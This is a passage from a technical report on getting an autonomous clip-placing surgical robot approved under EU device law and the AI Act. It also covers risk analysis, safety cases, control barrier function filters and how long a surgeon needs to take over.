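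For some high-risk devices, an independent expert panel also looks at the clinical evidence. The notified body must send its report to the panel if the device is a Class III implant, or a Class IIb device that delivers or removes medicines. The panel has 21 days to decide whether to give an opinion and 60 days in all to give it. The notified body must justify any departure from the opinion. The clip-placing robot would probably not go through this step even in Class III, because it is not an implant. This looks like a gap, because the step would cover a new type of absorbable clip sold with the robot, even though engineers can measure the clip's mechanical behaviour on a bench, but not the software that chooses where to put it.

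A company with a Class III device may ask an expert panel to review its clinical strategy before starting a study. This review is the nearest EU equivalent to the FDA's pre-submission and is probably worthwhile for a learned controller. The notified body cannot give this advice because the MDR forbids it to consult for the companies it assesses.

### Why equivalence rarely helps

A company can sometimes rely on clinical data from another device instead of collecting its own. To do so, it has to show that the two devices are equivalent in three respects:

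- Technical: similar design, conditions of use, properties and principles of operation. The MDR explicitly includes software algorithms among these properties.
- Biological: the same materials in contact with the same tissues.
- Clinical: the same purpose and site in the body, similar patients and the same kind of user.

Any remaining difference must not be clinically significant. The company cannot match one device biologically and another technically, just as it cannot use a split predicate in the United States.

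When the device is Class III and the other device belongs to a competitor, the company also needs a contract that gives it full and continuing access to the competitor's technical documentation, and few competitors would sign one.

Suppose that one did, and that its robot also placed clips under learned control. Under EU guidance, equivalence depends on how the algorithms work, their purpose and their clinical performance, and the code need not be identical. The company could therefore argue that two neural networks trained by behaviour cloning on gallbladder operations share a principle of operation. But two networks with the same architecture can behave differently on the same image if their training recordings differed, and they are most likely to do so on unusual anatomy, where the risk is greatest. To show that the difference has no clinical significance, the company would need to compare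 the two robots in operations on a wide range of patients, which would mean collecting most of the data it had hoped to avoid collecting.

Equivalence is easier to argue when a company compares a new version of the robot with its own earlier one, because it has both sets of files and can run both controllers on the same recordings. Equivalence is therefore mostly useful for a company's second product. For the first, clinical data from the da Vinci can still provide background on how often bile duct injuries occur and on the instruments' mechanical safety, but not evidence about the controller.

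### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU product laws listed in Annex I, such as the MDR, and if that law requires an assessment by an outside body.

"High-risk" under the Act does not correspond to Class III under the MDR. According to OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), most AI devices that need a notified body are high-risk under the Act, and the Act leaves their MDR class unchanged. The clip-placing robot would need a notified body even in Class IIa.

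A 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, narrows the idea of a safety component. According to its recitals, which explain the law's purpose, a component has a safety function if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. Systems that serve solely for user assistance, automation or convenience do not qualify. A company could therefore argue that its controller only automates a step and so is not a safety component. That would be hard to defend to a notified body, because the company probably also claims that the robot misplaces fewer clips, and the controller is clearly a system that "could have an adverse impact" on health. Someone could also argue that the controller is itself a medical device, which would make the safety-component question irrelevant. It is therefore prudent to plan for high-risk status.

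In June 2025, the coordination group and the AI Act's board jointly issued MDCG 2025-6, the official guidance on how the two laws fit together, as a set of answers to frequent questions. MDCG (2025) allows one notified body to assess the device under both laws. A company can also keep a single quality system and a single set of technical documentation if they cover the requirements of both laws.

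The AI Act's most useful addition for a learned controller is its requirement that training, validation and test data be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors, and that they reflect the setting in which hospitals will use the system. If the company recorded all its gallbladder operations at two university hospitals with one brand of camera, it would have to consider how the controller would perform in a district hospital with another brand. This requirement addresses distribution shift more directly than anything in the MDR. However, the Act sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently representative", and even a very large set of recordings may not include a rare duct anatomy.

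The robot must also record events automatically throughout its life, and the manufacturer must keep any logs it controls for at least six months. For the clip-placing robot, useful entries would include the software version, the movement commands, the times when the surgeon took over and, if storage allows, the images that led to each clip. After an injury, investigators could then check whether the controller mistook the main bile duct for the cystic duct or identified the cystic duct correctly but slipped while placing the clip.

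Under the human oversight requirements, the design must let the surgeon at the console understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. It must also help the surgeon stay aware of automation bias, one of the risks on Agler's list in the United States.

The Act also requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The manufacturer has to state the accuracy figures in the instructions for use, but the Act does not specify which accuracy measure to use. If a robot places 99% of clips correctly, the other 1% could be slightly crooked or could be closing the main bile duct. The notified body should therefore insist on separate figures for errors of different severity. If the controller keeps learning in use, the manufacturer also has to prevent the robot's own biased outputs from feeding back into its training.

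### The dates, as of December 2026

Few of these duties bind a surgical robot yet. In the original AI Act, the high-risk requirements for products such as medical devices were due to apply from 2 August 2027. Technical standards and national authorities were late, and the Commission proposed a delay. Parliament approved the delay on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). The Council, which represents the member states, adopted it on 29 June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). It was published as Regulation 2026/1744 in the Official Journal on 24 July (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026) and entered into force three days later.

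The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems now start on 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices. The Commission must publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on meeting them with the least extra work. It may also adopt delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, to lift particular AI Act requirements where a product law already gives equivalent protection.

Notified bodies designated under the MDR may assess high-risk AI, under certain conditions, for 18 months after the amendment's entry into force. That period ends in late January 2028, about six months before the duties begin, so a company should ask whether its notified body intends to apply for a full designation under the AI Act. If the first unit of a product model reached the market lawfully before the Act's cut-off date, the manufacturer can go on selling identical units without meeting the new requirements until it makes a significant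 change to the design. This favours controllers that stay unchanged after release, and it gives a company a reason not to update an ageing controller even when an update would make it safer.

The device rules may change as well. On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed a revision of the MDR that would also amend the AI Act's list of product laws (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The consultant Marcelo Trevino wrote in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* (September 2026) that the proposal would relax classification for certain devices, end fixed five-year recertification, create a route for breakthrough devices and make notified bodies' timelines more predictable.

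Parliament's public health committee voted on 3 December 2026 to keep most of the proposal, with some changes (RAPS, *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*). Health ministers reached a political agreement on their own version on 8 December, according to the Luxembourg ministry (Chronicle.lu, *Luxembourg Welcomes Agreement on Medical Device Regulations at EPSCO*, 2026). Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a single text. Until they do, the 2017 classification rules apply, and the AI Act's requirements are set to apply directly to devices from August 2028.

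### Should medical devices leave the AI Act's direct requirements?

The Commission's proposal would move the MDR from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I to Section B. Manufacturers of products under Section A must meet the Act's high-risk requirements directly, whereas the requirements apply to manufacturers of Section B products only when the EU writes them into the law covering those products. The July 2026 amendment moved machinery to Section B but left medical devices in Section A.

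Supporters of the move point first to duplication, because a company that makes surgical robots already has to manage risks, keep technical documentation, run a quality system and collect data after launch, all overseen by a notified body. *Navigating the interplay of MDR and AIA*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, described the rules for medical AI as "significantly more complex" since the AI Act arrived. Under one law, notified bodies would also need only one designation. According to EPR's *European Commission proposes a Regulation to simplify rules*, the Commission presents its proposal as a way to make the rules for devices with AI uniform and coherent.

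The main opponent is TÜV-Verband, Germany's association of technical inspection companies. After the committee vote, it warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. It repeated its objection to weaker AI requirements after the ministers' agreement, which suggests that both the committee's and the ministers' versions keep at least part of the Commission's idea. TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte* proposed lighter and cheaper assessments for manufacturers with a proven record of quality, instead of lower requirements for everyone. Some of the association's members are notified bodies and earn money from the assessments, so it is not neutral, but it knows what assessors find.

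The argument that the AI Act duplicates the MDR is right about quality systems and documentation, which MDCG 2025-6 already lets companies combine. It is weaker on the requirements that matter most for a learned controller, because the MDR contains nothing as specific as the AI Act's rules on representative data, event logs and automation bias. The European Parliament and Council stated in the July 2026 amendment that the AI Act complements the product laws without duplicating them.

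The effect of the move therefore depends largely on what replaces the direct requirements, and when. For machinery, the legislators ordered the Commission to write corresponding requirements into the machinery rules in time to apply by 2 August 2028, expressly to avoid a legal gap. If the final device reform contains the same obligation and deadline, patients would lose little from the move and companies would have one set of rules. Without a deadline, a manufacturer could certify a robot that cuts or clips under learned control before any EU law specified what the robot's training data had to represent.

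### Compared with the United States

Unlike the FDA, a notified body cannot write special controls for a new type of robot. It has to fit the clip-placing robot into the existing classes and general requirements, and a second notified body might reach a different view on Rule 22. The EU route is easier to enter because the lack of a similar device does not automatically push the robot into the highest class, but its outcome is harder to predict. Companies can usually read the FDA's summaries of its earlier decisions, while much of a notified body's reasoning stays in confidential files. The EU also has no general deadlines for notified bodies comparable to the FDA's review goals, although the Commission's proposal would introduce some.

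Neither the EU nor the US accepts the other's decision, but evidence gathered for one can often be used for the other. A company planning one clinical study for both should include a comparison with surgeons, which the FDA may want for a De Novo request or a PMA, and enough variety in hospitals and patients to satisfy an EU reviewer who asks whether the data are representative.

The United Kingdom left this system with Brexit, though Northern Ireland still follows the EU device rules. The AI Act does not apply to devices sold in Great Britain. There, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) administers regulations from 2002 that derive from the directives the MDR replaced, so they have no counterpart to Rule 22. Under transitional arrangements made in 2023, companies may sell MDR-certified devices in Great Britain until 30 June 2030, and in 2025 the MHRA announced plans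 to consult on accepting the CE mark indefinitely. An EU certificate is therefore the obvious way to bring the clip-placing robot to the UK market as well, though the company should confirm the current dates with the MHRA, which has been reforming its rules.

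## Building the risk analysis and the safety case

Reviewers in the United States and the European Union expect companies to provide a risk analysis. Companies usually produce one by following ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the current edition in 2019 and confirmed it in 2025. The standard requires companies to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels (ISO, 2019).

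### From a worry to a requirement

ISO 14971 breaks the vague statement "the robot might hurt someone" into parts that engineers can test. Harm is the injury, here a main bile duct blocked or torn by a clip. A hazard is a potential source of harm, here the closing force of the clip applier. A hazardous situation is a circumstance that exposes someone to the hazard, here jaws that surround the main bile duct and are about to close. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity.

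According to van Vroonhoven, in *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*, who convened the standard's working group, analysts can split the probability of harm into two factors:

P = P1 × P2

P1 is the probability that the hazardous situation occurs, and P2 is the probability that it then leads to harm. For the clip-placing robot, P1 is how often the controller brings the jaws to the wrong duct, and P2 is how often the surgeon then fails to notice and the clip does damage.

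Suppose the company sets its limit for P at 0.1% of operations, a third of the rate at which surgeons now injure the main bile duct. If surgeons overlook half of the wrong placements, and each one they overlook causes an injury, P1 must not exceed 0.2%. If they overlook only one in ten, P1 can be as high as 1%. The software requirement therefore depends on how often surgeons overlook wrong placements. The company should measure this on cases the controller got wrong, because scarred anatomy that misleads the controller will often mislead the surgeon too.

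When a risk exceeds the limit, the company has to reduce it, and van Vroonhoven gives the order in which to try the options:

1. Inherently safe design. The controller could bring the applier to the duct and leave the closing to the surgeon's hand.
2. Protective measures. The robot could pause before closing, or a runtime safety layer could keep the jaws out of a marked zone.
3. Information for safety. The instructions could exclude inflamed gallbladders, and training could teach surgeons what a wrong placement looks like.

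The company then estimates the risk again and checks whether the control has created a new one. Pausing the robot, for instance, leaves its jaws open around a duct that moves with every breath. If the remaining risk is too high and no further control is practicable, the company can argue that the benefits outweigh it. If that argument fails, it has to change the device, narrow the intended use or abandon the project. It also has to judge all the remaining risks together, since many small ones can add up to a large one.

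### Where a learned controller strains the method

When hand-written software moves an instrument the wrong way, an engineer can usually find the faulty instruction, correct it and repeat the test. A neural network has no single faulty instruction to correct, and retraining it to remove one error can make the controller behave differently on images it used to handle well. After each correction, the company therefore has to reconsider every hazard that involves the controller.

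Engineers can keep part of the software traceable. *Phase-Conditioned Action Contracts for Auditable Microsurgical Control* (You, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated injections under the retina in which a network proposes each movement and fixed rules remove whatever the current phase of the procedure forbids. Once the needle is lined up, for example, the rules cancel any sideways movement. Adding the rules to one frozen network raised the share of procedures it completed from 12% to 90%. The researchers could reconstruct all 96,350 commands exactly from a log of proposals, rules and commands.

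Such a log would show whether a rule failed or the network made a bad proposal, but not why the network made it. The rules also did not make the system accurate. In the main tests, the complete system broke no hard safety limit, but it came within 35 micrometres of the target in only 64% of attempts. A separately retrained version reached 75%, also without breaking a hard limit.

Probability is harder to estimate. The 2006 edition of IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, required manufacturers to assume that a dangerous software fault would occur with 100% probability, because experts had not agreed on how to estimate the probability. The Johner Institute, a German consultancy, explains that since a 2015 amendment this assumption applies only when a company assigns its software to a safety class. For new software, the institute considers a fault probability of at most one in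 100 uses defensible if developers wrote the code carefully and their tests ran nearly every line. That argument fails for a neural network, because a test on a single image runs practically all of the network's code without showing how it will handle the next image.

Some engineers conclude that software faults, being built in by design, have no probability at all. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* rejects this distinction between "random" hardware failures and "systematic" design failures as misleading. A design flaw causes a failure whenever the triggering conditions occur, but the conditions themselves arrive unpredictably. For the clip-placing robot, the conditions are mostly the patients. If wₖ is the share of patients in group k and pₖ is the controller's error rate in that group, then

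P1 = Σₖ wₖ pₖ

Suppose the controller errs in 0.1% of ordinary cases and 4% of severely inflamed ones. P1 is then about 0.3% in a hospital where 5% of patients are severely inflamed and about 0.9% in one where 20% are, with the same software. A single error rate in the risk file is therefore valid only for the mix of patients that produced it, and the company should record a rate for each group.

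Some patient groups are too rare for anyone to estimate their rate of harm. The companion guide to the standard, ISO/TR 24971, has a clause on risks whose probability cannot be estimated (ISO, 2020). Companies usually judge these risks by severity or assume the worst plausible probability. For a bile duct injury, both approaches lead the company to add a risk control that does not rely on the controller recognising the anatomy, or to exclude the group from the intended use.

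### What the other standards contribute

Several documents from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and from AAMI, a US standards body for medical technology, cover parts of the analysis. The table gives their status in December 2026.

| Document | Current edition | What it contributes | What it leaves open for a learned controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 62304 | 2006, amended 2015 | Planning, design, testing and change control for device software | Training, and validation of the finished device |
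| IEC 80601-2-77 | 2019, amended 2023 | Basic safety and essential performance of surgical robots as electrical and mechanical equipment | Whether the software recognises the anatomy |
| IEC TR 60601-4-1 | 2017 | Ways to describe a device's degree of autonomy and to consider it in the risk analysis | Pass marks, since it is only guidance |
| AAMI TIR34971 | 2023 | How to apply ISO 14971 to machine learning | Numerical limits |
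| ISO/TS 24971-2 | 2026 | The newer international guide on the same subject | Generative AI and large language models, which it excludes |

Under IEC 62304, software belongs in Class C, the strictest, if its failure could cause death or serious injury and controls outside the software do not make the risk acceptable. The clip-placing controller would probably start in Class C. The standard works well for the code that loads the network and sends commands to the motors. The testing organisation NSF points to its limitations for the software that developers use to define and train a model, although mistakes in that software can affect how the robot behaves in surgery. In July 2026 the Johner Institute reported that the committee was still preparing another draft of the second edition after nearly 1,500 comments, and that publication might slip to 2029.

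IEC TR 60601-4-1 breaks autonomy down by function, which is more informative than a single autonomy level. Either the human or the machine can perform each step of generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. The clip-placing robot could perform all three steps alone or leave the selection to the surgeon, and the risk analysis would differ between the two versions.

AAMI (2023) issued its guide jointly with the British standards body BSI. The guide is based on a 2022 report that the FDA had recognised, so it is a reasonable reference in a US submission. The international guide followed in June 2026 (ISO, 2026). In the final draft, ISO advised companies to set the device's acceptance criteria at the start of development, so that test results could not influence them. It also recommended a risk team that includes machine learning developers, usability specialists and people who know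 the clinical work. A gallbladder surgeon, for example, would know that pulling hard on the gallbladder can line up the cystic duct with the main bile duct until the two look like one tube.

IEC 63450, a standard for testing AI-enabled devices, is still a draft. Its public comment period ended in September, according to DIN's *Testing of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning-enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

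### The safety case and AMLAS

Under ISO 14971, a company compiles a file that links each hazard to its controls and tests, but the file may not explain why the company believes the tests are sufficient. A safety case supplies that reasoning. It starts with a claim, such as "the risk of clipping the main bile duct is acceptably low when surgeons use the robot as intended", divides it into smaller claims, and attaches evidence to each. Engineers often draw it as a tree in a format called Goal Structuring Notation. The FDA has recommended safety cases for infusion pumps, but neither US nor EU law requires one for a surgical robot.

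The most developed method for machine learning is AMLAS, from the University of York. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, combine a development process with reusable argument patterns. The process has six stages:

1. Scope: define the learned component, its surroundings and its share of the system's safety.
2. Requirements: turn that share into measurable performance and robustness.
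3. Data: specify, collect and check the data.
4. Training: build the model and justify the design choices.
5. Verification: test the model on data its developers have not used.
6. Deployment: integrate the model and check that the earlier assumptions still hold.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) describes a full application of AMLAS to a car's emergency brake for pedestrians and counts 34 pieces of resulting safety evidence. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) notes that AMLAS covers only components that developers train by supervised learning before release. That includes a frozen controller trained by behaviour cloning, but not one trained by trial and error in simulation or an adaptive model. Even behaviour cloning is an imperfect fit, because a controller's movements determine the next image it sees, whereas a pedestrian detector's output does not.

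### Scope and requirements for the bile duct

The company begins by deciding where the controller's job starts. Before clipping, careful surgeons clear away fat and scar tissue until they can see exactly two structures entering the gallbladder, the cystic duct and a small artery. The company could let the surgeon do this, confirm the view and then start the controller. This would make the learned task much smaller, but the safety case would then assume that surgeons have cleared the area before they start the controller.

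The next step is to choose what to measure. In the SAGES white paper *Regulating Digital Surgery to Balance Safety and Innovation*, Guzman, Marwaha and colleagues warn that technical benchmarks may not translate into patient safety, and that surgical software guides irreversible actions with no time to cross-check. A single accuracy figure, or an average distance between the jaws and the ideal clip site, could hide an occasional clip on the wrong duct.

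The company could therefore write three separate requirements. The figures are illustrative, and the first uses the 0.2% limit derived above.

| Requirement | Data it demands | Test that checks it | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The jaws surround the wrong structure in at most 0.2% of attempts | Operations in which an X-ray with dye confirmed which duct was which, including inflamed and unusual anatomy | Recordings from new hospitals, then complete attempts on phantoms and removed tissue, with results for each patient group | An anatomy too rare to appear in any data set |
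| The clip sits at least 3 mm from the junction with the main bile duct | Recordings on which surgeons have marked the junction | Measurement of every clip after it closes | Breathing or pulling moves the junction at the last moment |
| The controller stops in at least 99% of cases in which the duct cannot be identified | Images of hidden, bleeding or scarred ducts, labelled as unidentifiable by several surgeons | Hidden ducts mixed at random with ordinary ones | The surgeon takes over the hardest cases, possibly out of practice |

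The third requirement is that the company report how often the controller stops on ordinary anatomy. Otherwise, a controller could make few errors, and so meet the first requirement, by stopping whenever the image was difficult.

### The training data

Hawkins and colleagues want the data to be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. For the cystic duct, the company has to start with which patients the data cover. Recordings of planned operations on otherwise healthy adults with gallstones are easy to obtain, but they show little acute inflammation and few patients with scars from earlier surgery. Some people also have a very short cystic duct, or one that joins the bile ducts in an unusual place. The company needs a table of the number of patients in each of these groups, to show where the controller has had little data to learn from.

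The choice of surgeons also matters because behaviour cloning copies their habits as well as their skill. Its training minimises squared error, which averages the surgeons' movements when they disagree. If half the surgeons pass the applier 1 mm to the left of an obstacle and half pass it 1 mm to the right, the movement with the smallest total error is straight towards the obstacle. Developers can use training methods that preserve both options, such as diffusion models, but these usually count as generative AI, so the controller may fall outside the scope of ISO/TS 24971-2.

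The recordings may lack the situations that matter most to the risk analysis. Hospitals tend to keep and share videos of operations that went well. A case in which the surgeon stopped using the robot, or injured a duct, may be missing because of a lawsuit or because the camera was off. Expert recordings also contain few recoveries, because experts seldom bring the applier to the wrong place. You et al. dealt with a similar gap by running their controller, collecting the situations in which it failed and adding a corrected movement for each. A company cannot do this on patients, so it would have to collect failures in simulation, on phantoms or in animals.

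ISO requires test data to be disjoint from training data. One minute of video at 30 frames per second contains 1,800 nearly identical images. If software assigns images to the two sets at random, pictures of the same duct end up in both, and the test greatly overstates performance. The company should split the data by patient, and for the final test also by hospital and surgeon. In AMLAS, people outside the development team hold the final verification data. If developers see the results, adjust the controller and test again on the same patients, those patients' data has in effect become training data.

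### Training, verification and deployment

During training, the team records the data and settings used for each version of the controller, and why it chose one version over another. Independent testers then test the chosen version, which is no longer changed, against the requirements in the table. Recorded images can show whether the controller recognises the duct, but only complete attempts on a physical model show whether small errors accumulate as the robot moves.

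Suppose testers measure a wrong-duct rate of 0.2% in planned operations and 2% in patients with severe inflammation, and surgeons in a separate study overlook 40% of the wrong placements. The remaining risk is 0.08% for planned operations, within the 0.1% limit, and 0.8% for inflamed patients, eight times the limit. The company could exclude inflamed patients from the intended use, but it would still need to build in and test the pre-start check for inflammation. As van Vroonhoven explains, off-label use can count as reasonably foreseeable misuse, which the risk analysis has to cover.

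At deployment, the team confirms that the hospital's camera, lighting and instruments match those used in the tests, and that the logs and runtime limits work on the finished robot. The instructions should state the remaining risk, including the measured error rates. Unlike a warning, this disclosure describes a danger that the surgeon may not be able to avoid and has to weigh for each patient.

### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

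A team writing a safety case sets out to support a conclusion it already hopes is true. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who studies accidents, argued in 2011 that this encourages confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence for a belief and overlook evidence against it. In her view, analysts should try to show that a system is unsafe. The loss of a British Nimrod patrol aircraft supports her criticism. It caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the main dangers, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with a long service record was safe.

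Defenders of safety cases reply that a company without one still believes in its product, and that a written argument at least gives outsiders something specific to attack. Their method also includes looking for "defeaters", or reasons why a claim might be false. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) provides templates for defeaters and reports two workshops at which defence officials and outside experts looked for them.

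One defeater for the clip-placing robot might be that surgeons had considered all the inflamed patients in the test set suitable for robotic surgery, so the worst cases are missing. The company could answer by collecting data from consecutive patients, whether or not a surgeon considered them suitable, or by narrowing its claim. Listing defeaters improves a safety case, but the benefit depends on who writes them. A team that has spent years on a controller is likely to list the doubts it can already answer. The reply to Leveson is therefore convincing only if people with no stake in the product look for the defeaters, and if a single unresolved one is enough to stop the release.

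## Limiting the robot during operation and letting the surgeon take over

However good the safety case, the controller will sometimes choose the wrong duct. Two protections can still prevent an injury. A runtime safety layer, meaning software or hardware separate from the learned controller, can limit or stop the robot's movements, but it needs accurate information about where the anatomy is. The surgeon can also notice the mistake and take over, but needs enough time and attention to do so.

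### Fixed limits

The simplest safety layers compare each command or a sensor reading with a fixed limit. The table gives some of these limits for the clip-placing robot, with illustrative figures.

| Limit | Example | Error it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | The tip moves at no more than 10 mm/s | A slow approach to the wrong duct |
| Force | The arm stops pushing at 2 newtons | A clip on the wrong duct, which takes no unusual force |
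| Workspace | The tip stays inside a 40 mm box around the neck of the gallbladder | Any error inside the box, where the main bile duct may also lie |
| No-go zone | The tip stays out of a region around the main bile duct | A duct that has moved, or a zone around the wrong structure |
| Abort threshold | The robot stops and alerts the surgeon if blood covers the lens or an attempt lasts more than a minute | A confident mistake on a clear image |

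Engineers can test such limits thoroughly, because comparing two numbers is simple however complicated the network that produced the command. Deciding what the robot should do after it trips a limit is harder. Before the jaws reach the duct, it can hold still. If it stops with the jaws around the duct, each breath pulls the tissue against the metal, so it may be safer to open them and withdraw. Leaving a clip half closed may be worse than finishing it. The company therefore has to define a safe state for each phase of the task. Aborts have occurred in practice, in a study on live rabbits.

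Limits can also change with the phase of the procedure, as in the simulated retinal injections by You and colleagues. Their rules cancel sideways movement once the needle is aligned, allow at most 150 micrometres of movement per step during insertion, and block forward movement within 35 micrometres of the target. Adding the rules to the frozen network cut the share of attempts with a hard safety violation from 3.3% to zero across three sets of 500 simulated cases. The simulator did not model tissue deformation or sensing errors, so the result shows only that the rules worked as designed. The rules rely on other software to signal the phase. If that software indicated alignment too early, the rules would keep the needle on the wrong line.

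### Control barrier functions

A fixed speed limit has to suit the most dangerous spot, so it slows the robot everywhere. A control barrier function produces a limit that tightens as the robot gets closer to danger. Engineers choose a function h(x) of the robot's state x that is zero or positive in every safe state and negative in every forbidden one. For the clip-placing robot, h could be the distance in millimetres from the instrument tip to the no-go zone around the main bile duct. The safety layer then enforces

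ḣ(x) ≥ −α(h(x))

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes, and α is a function that equals zero at h = 0 and grows with h. Far from the zone, the robot may approach quickly. At the edge, h is zero and the condition becomes ḣ ≥ 0, so the robot may not go any closer. With the simplest choice, α(h) = γh for a constant γ, the condition implies

h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−γt)

which never falls below zero, so a robot that starts outside the zone stays outside.

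At each step, a filter looks for the permitted command u that is closest to the command u_c from the learned controller:

minimise ‖u − u_c‖² subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −γh(x)

If γ is 2 per second and the tip is 5 mm from the zone, the robot may approach at up to 10 mm/s. If the controller commands 15 mm/s towards the zone and 6 mm/s along its edge, the filter reduces the approach speed to 10 mm/s and leaves the speed along the edge unchanged. At 1 mm from the zone, it would allow an approach speed of only 2 mm/s. It does not change movements away from the zone. The filter works only on commands, so engineers can place it behind any controller.

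### The evidence from surgical tasks

Hu, Guan and colleagues (2026) placed a filter of this kind, called Safety-guaranteed Surgical Policy (*SSP*), behind three controllers, one trained by reinforcement learning guided by demonstrations, one trained by imitation learning, and one hand-written to follow a path. For each task, they learned a model of how the robot moves from 100 demonstrations, measured the model's largest prediction error, and tightened the barrier condition to allow for it. A second barrier kept the robot close to states that appeared in the demonstrations, where the model should be reliable. The researchers proved that a robot that starts safe stays safe as long as the model's error remains within the measured bound.

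They then placed a spherical or cylindrical no-go zone in each of four simulated training tasks and made 60 attempts with each combination of task, zone and controller. The table shows some of the results for the cylinder.

| Task and controller | Attempts that entered the zone, without → with filter | Tasks completed without entering it, without → with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up a needle, reinforcement learning | 98% → 0% | 0% → 87% |
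| Picking up a needle, imitation learning | 100% → 5% | 0% → 12% |
| Moving a block between pegs, imitation learning | 100% → 10% | 0% → 65% |
| Retrieving gauze, imitation learning | 75% → 18% | 13% → 20% |
| Reaching a needle, path follower | 92% → 17% | 8% → 27% |

On a da Vinci Research Kit, a laboratory version of the surgical robot, the reinforcement-learning controller entered the zone in all ten trials without the filter and in none of the ten with it. With so few trials, the true entry rate with the filter could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

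The simulation results are more informative but mixed. The filter greatly reduced entries into the zone in every row of the table but did not always prevent them. If the theorem's conditions had held, no attempt that started safely could have entered the zone, so at least one condition must have failed. One possibility is timing, because the proof assumes continuous control and a real controller acts in steps.

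The second row shows a different problem. Without a filter, the imitation-learning controller picked up the needle in 99% of attempts, but always passed through the forbidden zone. With the filter, it picked up the needle without entering the zone in only 12%. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) describes a mechanism that may explain this. A filter can create new resting points, where the robot stops short of its goal, and can also cause endless loops. Chen and colleagues removed such resting points in simulation by tuning the controller and filter together, but their method is for linear systems with linear controllers.

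*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) tested a simpler filter, which switches abruptly to a safe controller, on a robot that worked from camera images. The filter stopped the robot from spilling the contents of a bag but also stopped it from lifting the bag.

Detours can also be risky. In another experiment, Hu and colleagues had the path follower cut along a planned line in a model lung, and the filter bent the path around a protected region. In a real cancer operation, leaving the planned line might bring the cut too close to the tumour, so the surgeon would have to decide whether to continue.

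### What the guarantee assumes

The proof applies to a model of the robot and its surroundings. In a patient, that model can be wrong in several ways.

The first is the position of the no-go zone. Hu and colleagues defined the zones themselves, so the filter always had the correct positions. In a gallbladder operation, a person or a system has to find the main bile duct. If the learned controller's own vision network also draws the zone, a single mistake can make both the controller and the filter fail, because a network that takes the main duct for the cystic duct will draw the zone around the wrong duct. The company needs a separate source for the duct's position, such as a surgeon who marks the duct on the screen or a fluorescent dye that makes bile ducts glow under near-infrared light.

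Even when the robot identifies the main duct correctly, its measurement of the duct's position can be wrong. If the measured position can be off by 3 mm, the zone has to extend 3 mm beyond the duct. But the cystic duct joins the main duct, and the requirements in the safety case allowed a clip as close as 3 mm to the junction. A slightly larger margin would forbid some correct clip sites, so the filter's usefulness here depends on how precisely the robot can locate the junction. The filter also has to cover the whole instrument, whereas the zones in the experiments applied only to its tip.

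The second is movement. When the duct moves, its speed becomes part of ḣ. Suppose the tip is 1 mm from the zone, γ is again 2 per second, and breathing moves the duct towards the instrument at 5 mm/s. The filter lets the gap close at no more than 2 mm/s, so the robot must retreat at 3 mm/s or more. If another instrument blocks its way, no command satisfies the condition and the guarantee no longer holds. The duct also moves when the robot pulls on the gallbladder, and predicting how far requires an accurate model of the patient's tissue. The no-go zones in the experiments did not move.

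The third is the error bound. Errors can exceed the largest one found in a set of tests, and distribution shift affects the filter's model as well as the controller. The second barrier in the work of Hu and colleagues helps when the instrument strays from familiar positions, but not when it is in a familiar position among unfamiliar tissue.

### How long a takeover needs

If the safety layer misses an error, the surgeon has to see it, decide to act and press the stop control, and the robot then has to halt. The following figures are illustrative. An instrument moves at 10 mm/s, and the human and system delays add up to 1.2 seconds. Before it begins to stop, it travels

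10 mm/s × 1.2 s = 12 mm

If the main bile duct is 5 mm away, the instrument reaches it before stopping. To stop in time, its speed must stay below 5 mm / 1.2 s, or about 4.2 mm/s, and slightly lower once braking distance is included.

The same calculation can be used to set the barrier function. When h is a distance, the condition limits the approach speed to γh, so at its current speed the robot is always at least 1/γ seconds from the zone. The earlier γ of 2 per second leaves only half a second. To leave 1.2 seconds, γ must be at most 0.83 per second, which again limits the speed to 4.2 mm/s at 5 mm from the zone. Hu and colleagues compared values of γ from 5 to 25, and the average safety margin fell by about half over that range. Near the zone, those values guarantee at most about 0.2 seconds, so a filter that uses them has to work without the surgeon's help.

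The 1.2 seconds is only an assumption, and surgical data to replace it are scarce. Nagy and Haidegger (2022), in *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, call time the most crucial factor in a handover but note that studies of surgical automation rarely test handovers. Most measurements come from research on self-driving cars:

- *Exploring the impact of display types of information about autonomous driving*, a small study with six participants in each group, reports mean reaction times between 0.44 and 2.07 seconds, depending on the participants' sex, the display and the complexity of the scene. With 5 mm of clearance, these correspond to speed limits of about 11 and 2.4 mm/s, before any system delay.
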